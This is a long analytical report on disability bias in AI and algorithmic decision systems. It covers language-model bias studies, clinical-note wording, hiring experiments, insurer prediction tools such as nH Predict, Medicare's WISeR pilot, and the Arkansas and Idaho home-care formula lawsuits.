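AccessEval's automatic judge was also a language model, and its marks correlated closely with those of three human annotators (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The annotators used the same marking instructions, so the correlation shows that the judge applied them much as people did. But the instructions cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, and an answer could score well on all four and still sound pitying toward the person who asked.

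### Disabilities left out and newer models

| Study | Disabilities tested | Who or what scored the output |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | Nine broad types, from vision impairments to mental and behavioural disorders | Software, checked on a sample by three people |
| Kim and colleagues | Vision; hearing and speech; mobility; neurodiversity and learning; mental health | Four raters with lived experience of disability, plus one adjudicator |
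| Lichtenberg and colleagues | Blind, deaf, deafblind, mute and mobility impaired people | Software |
| Tian and colleagues | Mobility impairment, blindness, deafness; bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety | Software and three non-disabled raters |
| Bombieri and colleagues | Autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression | Software |

Every study includes blindness and deafness, but none has a separate category for intellectual disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are hard to see in a picture, so their study doesn't show how a model would draw a person with an intellectual disability if asked. The studies also largely omit chronic pain and fatigue. Even DisaBench had no author with direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing. All 175 of its prompts are in English, but a term that is official in one language may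 be offensive in another.

The evidence on whether newer or larger models do better is mixed. In AccessEval, the share of disability questions with a worse mark from the judge fell from 51% for Llama 3 to 45% for Llama 3.1 at the same size, but the share with a more negative tone rose slightly. AccessEval concludes that size improves accuracy but not tone. Among the Qwen models it tested, however, the share with a worse mark fell from 57% at half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 31% at 3 billion, then was slightly higher, between 34% and 36%, in larger models up to 32 billion.

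Image models of several generations, including two commercial ones from Google and OpenAI, still depict disabled people in wheelchairs by default. Tests of GPT-4o or Llama 3 are weak evidence about the latest language models. The most recent models in any of these experiments were tested in a study of clinical notes.

### Stigmatizing words in clinical notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a doctor writes about a patient changes what a model recommends. For example, a doctor can write that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting" that his pain is still a ten. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note about an invented patient for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with wording that cast doubt on the patient, blamed the patient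 or used demeaning terms, but kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same.

The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each version of the notes with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and other characteristics. The models had to choose among four courses of action. For fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain with no laboratory test to confirm it, the least responsive choice was to tell the patient to follow the existing treatment. The most responsive was to add a drug, pregabalin, and complete the forms for adjustments at work. Each choice scored 0, 50 or 100 points, with higher scores for more comprehensive care.

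All nine models recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language, although some hardly changed their recommendations for particular conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted recommendations significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment, and recommendations for fibromyalgia changed most. The wording mattered far more than the patient's age, gender or race.

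Higher scores do not always mean better care. For instance, a stronger dose of an opioid gets more points on the scale, and a cautious doctor might have good reasons to choose less. But whichever recommendation is right, the same patient with the same test results should not receive different treatment because a previous doctor wrote "claims" instead of "reports".

Huang and colleagues ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They then tried the maximum setting on the most affected model for each condition, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. A model that doesn't detect a loaded phrase will copy it into the rewritten note.

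The study bears on disability only indirectly. All four conditions can be disabling, and for fibromyalgia the choices included support at work, which some patients need to keep a job. But the researchers varied the wording, not the disability, so the results don't show whether a disabled patient gets worse recommendations than a non-disabled one. The study is most relevant to people whose symptoms no test can confirm. Their claims for treatment or benefits often depend on whether a clinician believed them, and a model given the file later may repeat the clinician's doubt.

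### Disability and hiring decisions

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) varied disability among generated job candidates. Each candidate had measured qualifications and a stated gender, race and disability status. The study had 29 models make hiring decisions for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment.

Twenty of the models had been through alignment training, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on selected examples so that its answers follow instructions and conform to human norms. These models chose disabled candidates 6% less often, on average, than otherwise identical non-disabled ones. They chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. The results for disability varied between models, and some favoured disabled candidates.

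To isolate the effect of alignment training, the researchers compared ten models before and after it. The disability penalty grew by 152%, from roughly 3% fewer selections to roughly 8% fewer.

Part of that increase arose because alignment made the models give more weight to the whole profile. Before alignment, they gave almost no weight to anything in it, including qualifications. Alignment raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it raised the disability penalty, so disability counted for less relative to qualifications after training. However, the added weight on the whole profile cannot explain why training increased an advantage for women and Black candidates but a disadvantage for disabled ones.

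Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the training examples may be responsible. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only family of models in the study with fully public training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The gap was wider for examples arguing for a group's equal standing, which were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. This is a correlation in one family of models. Repeating the training with more examples about disability would test the explanation directly.

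Human employers discriminated more than the models did, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses than applicants without disabilities in earlier field experiments that the study uses for comparison. Replacing a typical human screener with one of these models might reduce discrimination against disabled applicants. However, if many employers use the same model, an applicant could face the same penalty at each one.

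### Missing facts and prejudiced text

Prejudiced text and missing facts need different remedies. If a model recommends too little help because the patient is described as difficult in a note, removing the insult may be enough. But rewording the note won't supply a missing fact, such as the stairs the patient has to climb.

The hiring study provides the most direct evidence on missing facts. When a profile listed no work experience, the models had less evidence of the candidate's ability, and they penalized women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than other candidates with the same gap. Alignment training added about 7% to this penalty for disabled candidates, 6% for women and 5% for Black candidates. An applicant who has spent three years in and out of hospital is also more likely to have such a gap.

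In the clinical notes, the effect of wording is harder to separate from the effect of facts than it appears from the design. One neutral version states that a patient has about eight to ten pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them in the emergency department. The stigmatizing version calls him "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor, and omits the number of crises and the reason for the visits. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the missing information rather than the wording. Prejudice probably affects real files in a similar way, since a doctor who has decided that a patient is exaggerating has less reason to record the details.

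A cleaner experiment would vary the two separately. A researcher could write four versions of Ruth's file, with or without her home circumstances, and in neutral or doubting language, then ask a model how many hours of help she needs each week. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Ruth's file | Neutral wording | Doubting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, kitchen and sister's help recorded | 14 hours | 11 hours |
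| Diagnosis, operations and medicines only | 6 hours | 4 hours |

In this example, Ruth loses eight hours when facts are missing from the neutral file and three when the full file uses doubting language. An agency with these results would do better to send someone to look at her home than to buy software that rewords its notes. Different numbers could reverse that advice. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang, Shen and Thaler ran this kind of test on a care or benefits file, so their results do not show which problem is larger for someone like Ruth.

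Such a test would also need an independent assessment of Ruth's needs, like the fourteen hours in this example, to show whether the model had given her too little help. In a hiring experiment, two identical candidates should have the same chance, so any gap counts against the model. But Ruth should get more help than an applicant who can climb stairs, so the researcher couldn't use equal treatment as the standard.

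### From a prompt to a deployed system

These experiments show that a change in wording can change a model's output, but not how often this happens to patients or claimants. Estimating that would require knowing how many real notes contain stigmatizing language, which organizations give those notes to a model, and what staff do with the result. For example, a doctor might ignore a poor recommendation if they know the patient, or accept it if they have only six minutes.

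The model in a deployed product may also behave differently from the one in the experiment, because the company selling it may have added instructions, trained it on medical records or connected it to a database. Huang and colleagues used short invented notes and four fixed choices. A hospital's file may run to hundreds of pages, and one loaded sentence in it could have less influence or could reappear in every later summary. The product might do better or worse than the bare model, and the only way to find out is to test it in the setting where it is used.

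Most of the experiments state the disability outright. In practice, a file may not identify someone as disabled, as the surveys and health records show, and software may respond to indirect signs such as a gap in employment or slow typing. A model could treat the word "disabled" fairly and still penalize those signs, so passing a prompt test does not show that a system treats disabled people fairly.

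The results also do not apply to every kind of AI analytics. A scoring formula does not take the notes as input, so the word "insists" cannot affect its scores. Researchers have to look for its errors in the scores that hospitals and insurers use.

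## Observed healthcare systems: risk scores and coverage decisions

Hospitals use risk scores to estimate which patients are likely to die or suffer complications, and insurers use similar predictions to manage how long they pay for care. *Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits* (Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman, 2025), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, describes three ways such predictions could lead to discrimination against disabled patients.

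One is the shortage of data on disabled patients, which can make a model less accurate for them than for other people.

Another is past discrimination. Doctors have sometimes withheld useful treatment because they thought a disabled patient's quality of life was poor or expected the treatment to be futile. Some of those patients died for lack of treatment, and a model trained on their records may learn that disabled people are likely to die. Suppose a type of pneumonia kills 10% of patients who get intensive treatment and 40% of those who don't, whether or not they are disabled. Doctors treat 90% of non-disabled patients but only 50% of disabled ones. The death rates are then:

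- Non-disabled patients: (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 13%
- Disabled patients: (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 25%

A model that ignores treatment could estimate a disabled patient's risk of death at 25%, although the risk with treatment is 10%. A doctor who withholds treatment because of the higher estimate will raise the patient's actual risk toward 25%.

The remaining problem is that models can overestimate frailty, a reduced ability to recover from illness or surgery. They may infer it from signs such as slow walking, a weak grip, slow speech, previous operations and frequent contact with health services. Ruth cannot walk, has had several operations and sees clinicians often, but none of this shows that her heart or lungs are weak. Binkley and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a wrong assumption in the algorithm rather than to incomplete data, but walking speed is also a poor proxy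 for frailty in someone who uses a wheelchair.

A mistaken prediction can affect more than one decision. Once it is in a patient's record, an insurer may use it to refuse a treatment, and the patient may not know the prediction exists.

Binkley and colleagues also expect AI to bring benefits. They suggest a model that matches patients with local services, because the best long-term help for a newly disabled person is often an introduction to an independent living centre or a similar community organization. For Ruth, that might mean advice on getting a ramp. They also think developers could use fairly small datasets to adapt general models to disabled patients. The comment draws on earlier literature and does not measure harms or benefits in a working system.

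### Frailty scores and stable disabilities

The best-documented example of the frailty problem involved the Clinical Frailty Scale, a chart that does not use AI. A clinician assigns the patient one of nine levels, from very fit to terminally ill, based largely on how active the patient is and how much help they need. Canadian geriatricians developed the scale for older people. When an 85-year-old who lived independently last year starts to need help with washing, the change often means that their health is failing in several ways at once.

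A person with a lifelong disability may need the same help for a different reason. Daniel, an invented patient, is 35 and has cerebral palsy. He works full time, has a healthy heart and lungs, and has needed someone to wash and dress him since childhood. The scale's seventh level, "severely frail", describes people who depend completely on others for personal care, whatever the cause. A clinician who followed that wording would put Daniel at level 7, the same level as an 85-year-old who had lost those abilities in the past six months.

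The chart measures how much help a person needs, but not when the need began or whether it is growing. The older patient's need for help is evidence of decline. Daniel's needs have not changed in 30 years, so they are weak evidence of how well he would recover from pneumonia.

On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England, published advice on critical care during the COVID-19 pandemic. NICE told hospitals to assess adults for frailty on admission, and it considered the likely benefit of critical care separately for patients who scored 5 or more, as Daniel would have, and those who scored less.

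Disability organizations objected, and on 25 March NICE amended the advice. It told clinicians not to use the scale for younger people or people of any age with a stable long-term disability, such as cerebral palsy, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually. The correction does not show whether any hospital had refused critical care in the previous five days because of a score.

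Software that uses "needs help with washing" as a sign of frailty would misjudge Daniel in the same way, unless its developers had given it a way to recognize a stable disability. Anyone could read the frailty chart and see what was wrong with it, and NICE corrected its advice with a few sentences. The mistake would be harder to find in a model with thousands of inputs, because the same assumption might be spread across many of them.

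NICE's exemption also works only if someone knows that the patient's disability is stable, and health records rarely have a field for disability. Recording when each need began would help clinicians and software distinguish Daniel from the 85-year-old.

### Predicting the length of rehabilitation

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. More than half of its members have a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer manages their benefits. After a hospital stay, some of these members need post-acute care, such as daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer decides whether to pay for this care and when to stop paying.

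UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has since July 2019 used a tool called nH Predict, which its subsidiary naviHealth runs. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict uses the experience of similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much therapy they will have and how much function they will regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital, where they will go afterwards and how much help they will need from carers.

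Such a comparison depends on what counts as similar. Suppose Ruth, who uses a wheelchair because of a spinal injury, breaks her shoulder. Other women her age with the same fracture spent an average of 16 days in a nursing facility, but they could walk, so they could leave with one arm in a sling. Ruth needs both arms to push her wheelchair and to move between it and her bed, so she may need seven weeks. If the tool takes her spinal injury into account, it may find very few women with both injuries, and those few may have gone home sooner because they had a step-free home or a full-time assistant.

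The length of past stays is also a doubtful measure of need, as delivered hours were for Lena. Some patients may have left on day 16 only because their insurer stopped paying.

These are weaknesses of the method in general. UnitedHealth has not published all the facts that nH Predict uses, so outsiders cannot tell what it would predict in a case like Ruth's. A prediction could also help her. If a nurse knew two weeks ahead that Ruth would need a hoist or more help at home, the nurse could arrange it in time, and UnitedHealth says this kind of planning is one purpose of the tool. Whether a prediction helps or harms a patient depends largely on what the insurer does when the predicted day arrives and the patient is not ready.

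### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

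UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use the predictions to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the stay is still necessary. Coordinators can approve more care, but only a doctor can refuse it. UnitedHealth says its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

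Even if that is accurate, the predictions could affect patients by changing when reviews happen. A patient with a short predicted stay might be reviewed sooner, and then face more reviews if they stayed longer than predicted. If each review had an independent 5% chance of ending in a wrongful denial, a patient with six reviews would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful denial. Potter also cites reporting by the news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so a coordinator would have a reason to question a longer stay, whoever made the final decision.

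Many news reports and social media posts attribute a "90% error rate" to nH Predict. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients refused coverage, that would mean 20 appeals, 18 reversals, and 9,980 denials that nobody re-examined. People with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate would be lower than 90%. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them.

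The court will not settle that question. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A win for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth broke this promise, but not that the predictions were inaccurate or that a particular patient needed more care.

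The evidence may still reveal a good deal about how the tool works in practice. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's design, its expected benefits and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also hand over documents from its internal AI review board, but it can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. An outside expert would need those to test how the tool treats disabled patients.

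By early December 2026 the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask permission to represent other patients in a class action. The trial cannot start before about December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

### The Senate's figures on denials

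*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on data the subcommittee obtained from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a summary in testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities increased ninefold. Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was 16 times its overall denial rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

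Unlike the 90% figure, these rates come from a government investigation. Denials became much more common at UnitedHealth in the years after it started using nH Predict, but the rates don't show that the tool caused the increase. Several other things changed in 2019, including the arrival of naviHealth, with its own staff and procedures. The rates are for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to pay before care begins. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse such requests, and that the tool plays no part in decisions about rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care.

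A denial rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong, but the health department's inspector general found in 2022 that Medicare Advantage plans had improperly denied or delayed care, including care in skilled nursing facilities. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* cites this finding and notes that such denials can affect people with complex needs the most.

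In July 2026 two senators wrote to the three insurers about newer inspector general reports on post-acute denials. In their letter to UnitedHealth, they acknowledge that large insurers claim to be reducing the burden of prior authorization (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The Senate's published rates do not compare disabled members with others. Most people who need daily nursing or therapy have at least a temporary functional limitation, but we cannot tell from an overall rate whether someone like Ruth, who was disabled before her injury, is more likely to get a denial than someone who was not.

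### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed for a limited set of procedures in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six companies review the requests, each with its own algorithm, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that CMS and one of the companies declined to explain how that company's algorithm worked.

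A company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, which gives it a financial reason to deny requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes some safeguards that CMS has added. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

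Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country, covering the two years before the pilot and its first six months. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other procedures studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

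The comparison with other states makes it likely that the pilot caused the drop. But the researchers could not tell whether patients missed care they needed or care that would have done them little good. The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of requiring approval. In Ohio, the reviewing company told CMS shortly before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Doctors may have ordered fewer procedures because of the paperwork.

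According to records EFF obtained, one request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS's standard was three days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Hospitals in the University of Washington system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a decision, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for injections in April, according to a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Doctors described patients crying in pain. These accounts are good evidence of delay and suffering, but they come from people who chose to complain. Nobody has yet published a review of whether the 20,000 refusals were correct.

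*Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, published by PYMNTS, reports that the reviewing company in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had looked at them. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first. Their review caught many requests that should have passed, but those patients may have had to wait.

Missing records could make this process harder for disabled people. Suppose a rule requires patients to try exercise therapy before an injection, and the only clinic near Ruth has no equipment she can use. Her request would contain no record of therapy, just as if she had never tried to get it. The results published so far don't show how often this happens, because they don't separate disabled patients from others.

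The pilot affects fairly few people for now. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* projected a modest impact in the first year, since the procedures account for a small share of spending. CMS may add more services and regions later. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to end it, and the pilot was still running in early December 2026. Opponents in Congress may try again in the next spending bill, since the current funding law expires on 11 December.

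### Why so little is known about accuracy for disabled patients

The most direct way to test whether a hospital's model works for disabled patients is to compare its predictions with their actual outcomes, and to do the same for everyone else. Published audits of this kind are very hard to find. Binkley and colleagues write that disabled people have received little attention compared with other groups at risk from biased AI. Cross and colleagues' review of bias in medical AI mostly gives examples involving race and income. Emeto likewise reports a lack of audits of AI for heart disease. None of the three set out to count audits across medicine, so they may have missed a few.

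*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two models used at Stanford's hospital to predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Doctors use such predictions to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for future care. The audit compared results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but not by disability. Both models had lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race was listed as "Other". An overall figure would not have shown this difference.

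The work took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, and clinicians named poor demographic data as one of the main obstacles to doing it routinely. An audit that compared patients by disability status would have even poorer data to work with.

Small samples would also make a model's accuracy hard to measure. Suppose a hospital's model had flagged 14 of 20 wheelchair users who died within a year. Its sensitivity would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell whether the model was good or poor. Combining all disabled patients would give a larger sample but could hide differences between them. Emeto recommends reporting results separately for each type of disability, but warns that publishing results for very small groups could make individual patients identifiable.

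A hospital that has checked its model only by sex, age and race has no evidence that it works equally well for disabled patients. The model could still be accurate for them. A patient who sees doctors often may have a fuller record than most, which might make the model's predictions for that patient unusually accurate.

An audit can also have the same errors as the model it tests. Lu and colleagues asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year or two, and compared the models' predictions with the answers rather than with actual deaths. If doctors underestimate how long disabled people will live, a model with the same bias will appear accurate. Using actual deaths would solve that problem but not the one in the pneumonia example, where the model predicts that 25% of disabled patients will die and 25% do. To find that error, an auditor would also have to check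 who received treatment.

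## Court cases: formulas that cut home care in the United States

Disabled people notice at once when their state cuts their home care, and they can sue, whereas patients rarely learn how a hospital's model scored them. Lawsuits in Arkansas and Idaho forced officials to hand over the rules and data behind such cuts and answer lawyers' questions about them.

### From an interview to an amount of care

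Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A disabled person entitled to care in an institution, such as a nursing home, can choose paid help at home instead. The state decides how much of that help to fund.

A nurse or other assessor visits, asks questions and records the answers on an assessment instrument, a standard questionnaire whose answers a formula can turn into a score, a category or a budget. In Arkansas, nurses used to set the hours themselves after the interview. Arkansas, Idaho and Nebraska have all used software for that step:

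| State | What the software does with the answers | Where its numbers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, from 2016 | Sorts the person into a tier with a fixed number of hours | Researchers wrote the sorting rules; the state chose the hours |
| Idaho, from about 2011 | Adds dollars to a starting amount, or subtracts them, according to the answers | Statistical software fitted the amounts to records from 2009 and 2010 |
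| Nebraska, from July 2025 | Puts the person in a group with an index of need, which determines a budget tier | Researchers calculated the index from assessments in many places |

Only Idaho's formula resembles machine learning, because software calculated its dollar amounts from past cases. The amounts then stayed fixed, and anyone with the list could have done the sum on paper. Arkansas and Nebraska both took their instruments from interRAI, an international nonprofit network of health researchers whose tools are used in nearly half of US states.

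### Arkansas: sixty answers and a tier

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and wash. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse gave her 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed. An aide came in the morning, at lunchtime and in the evening, then put her to bed, where she stayed in one position until the aide came back 11 hours later. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told Dobbs she would now get 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved.

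According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials approved the merger of two home-care programmes in January 2016 on the understanding that the state would start to allocate hours with an "objective tool". The state chose interRAI's Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. According to a summary of the litigation by the legal research service Midpage (2017), nurses had set the hours at their own discretion for about 17 years, and the new system removed that discretion.

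The RUGs rules fill about 20 printed pages. Assessors asked a long list of questions, but only about 60 items counted towards the hours of care, among them fever, weight loss and use of a ventilator. The software worked through the answers like a flowchart until it reached a tier. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. Any system of tiers treats some people with different needs alike, but in this one a small difference in an assessor's judgement could also put two nearly identical people in different tiers. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who leads interRAI and began developing such algorithms in the 1980s, did not think this was wrong, and believed that any such system has difficult cases at the margins.

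The assessment could miss a need entirely if its questions did not fit that need. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who led the challenge, found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for one client because the client was an amputee. The answer was literally true but misleading, as "condition stable" was for Ruth. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move a person into a tier with fewer hours, but Fries denied this.

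Other errors came from the company that installed the software. It used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, which advocates discovered only through the litigation, as The Markup (2020) also reported. Fries later told the state that this omission had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries. That would be nearly 1,700 people if the programme had 8,800 members at the time, the figure given by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Fries did not call the omission an error. New York used the same version, and he considered the choice between the two versions marginal, although he thought the one that included diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better.

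The company also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error nobody defended. It produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours of care. In internal emails, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although the department had not known about the error either. One official eventually argued for compensating them.

### The Ledgerwood litigation

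Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, relied on care from his mother, who had given up her job and received a small hourly payment from the state. He and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs, sued in federal court in 2016 after the state cut their care hours. During the hearing, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's tier from her assessment. Fries did so, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state agreed to restore Jacobs's hours.

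The federal judge ruled for the claimants, and Dobbs briefly got her 56 hours back. The state then rewrote its notices to comply with the ruling, resumed using the algorithm and cut her hours again. While she was appealing, the state restored them. De Liban says this happened around the time the cerebral palsy error was discovered, but the department gave no reason.

Ledgerwood and six others filed a second case in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had adopted RUGs without properly notifying the public. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the first appeal, they alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%. Dobbs had lost the same share. The claimants described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and missing treatments. In November 2017, the state's Supreme Court accepted that money could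 not make up for such harm and left in place an order protecting the seven.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the method properly. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the department responded within days with an emergency rule that skipped public notice, and that Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. A new rule, adopted with proper notice, took effect that October, and Griffen's court lifted the ban. The Supreme Court then dismissed the remaining appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because the ban was no longer in effect.

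The claimants therefore won on procedure. Griffen ruled on what the department had told the public about RUGs, and the ruling would have applied even if the algorithm had been perfect.

Arkansas switched to another system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought both systems, describes the new one as technically simpler but still algorithmic. It classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, rather than cutting their hours, and many lost their help before they could appeal. The account ends in 2023, and the department's page about the litigation, which it archived in April 2026, covers only RUGs, so neither source establishes which formula Arkansas uses now.

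### Idaho: a formula built on 733 records

In Idaho, some adults with developmental disabilities lost as much as 42% of their budgets around 2011. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012 and came to cover all of the roughly 3,600 people on the programme.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, ticked boxes on a six-page form, and copied the answers into a computer. The software started from an amount called the constant, then raised or lowered it. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. Her age reduced it by $3,190.68 and her living situation added $8,881.87, for a total of $30,167.94 before the software processed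 her other answers. "Total support" with using the toilet produced a larger budget than "assistance". The assessor had to copy some scores by hand from 13 pages of a separate booklet and add them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Officials had derived the dollar amounts from the records of past participants, most of which turned out to be unusable:

| Stage | Records left |
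|---|---|
| Records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After removing those that were plainly wrong | About 2,200 |
| After removing those whose Medicaid number matched nobody | About 1,570 |
| After removing most of those with incomplete or unbelievable entries | 998 |
| Records the statistical software could use | 733 |

One of the unbelievable entries was a budget of $24 million. The last 265 records dropped out because they lacked essential assessment answers, but the department did not look into this when it built the formula. It finished with 21% of the records it had started with. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently because it left the first 1,300 discarded records out of the starting total.)

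The department argued that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. That defence would be reasonable if the records had gone missing at random, but the department's own analyst found that one region had far fewer records than its size warranted because it had changed how it kept its database. The court also inferred from the many known errors that there were others nobody had found. It did not establish whether the discarded records belonged to people with greater needs. If they did, the formula would have been based on people who needed less care.

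The formula's target may also have been a problem. The department needed complete totals of paid claims to build the formula, which suggests that it predicted past spending. If so, someone who had gone without a service, like Lena in her understaffed district, would have looked cheaper to support.

Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. They argued that the average participant spent less than their budget. The court was not persuaded, because an average surplus doesn't help people whose own budgets are too small. Reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets that went through reconsideration, a form of human review, before the state abolished it. The department had never counted how many people had inadequate budgets, and it had not recalculated the formula every year although it knew it should. One manager testified that lawyers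 had advised the department to stop testing during the case.

The court held that the unreliable formula "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and so violated the constitutional right to due process. This ruling went further than the one in Arkansas because it concerned the quality of the calculation itself. The court told the two sides to agree on a better formula and on regular tests of its accuracy. It also found that the state could not use a publisher's copyright as a reason to keep the scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. The *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) separately gave participants the right to inspect and copy the information behind their budgets.

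The settlement required clearer notices, copies of the completed scoring booklet and a written definition of the "health and safety" need that would justify a higher budget, according to The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Idaho also had to replace the formula. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, the state promised a new budget system by 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022, but the system was still unfinished in 2024. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, represents the participants.

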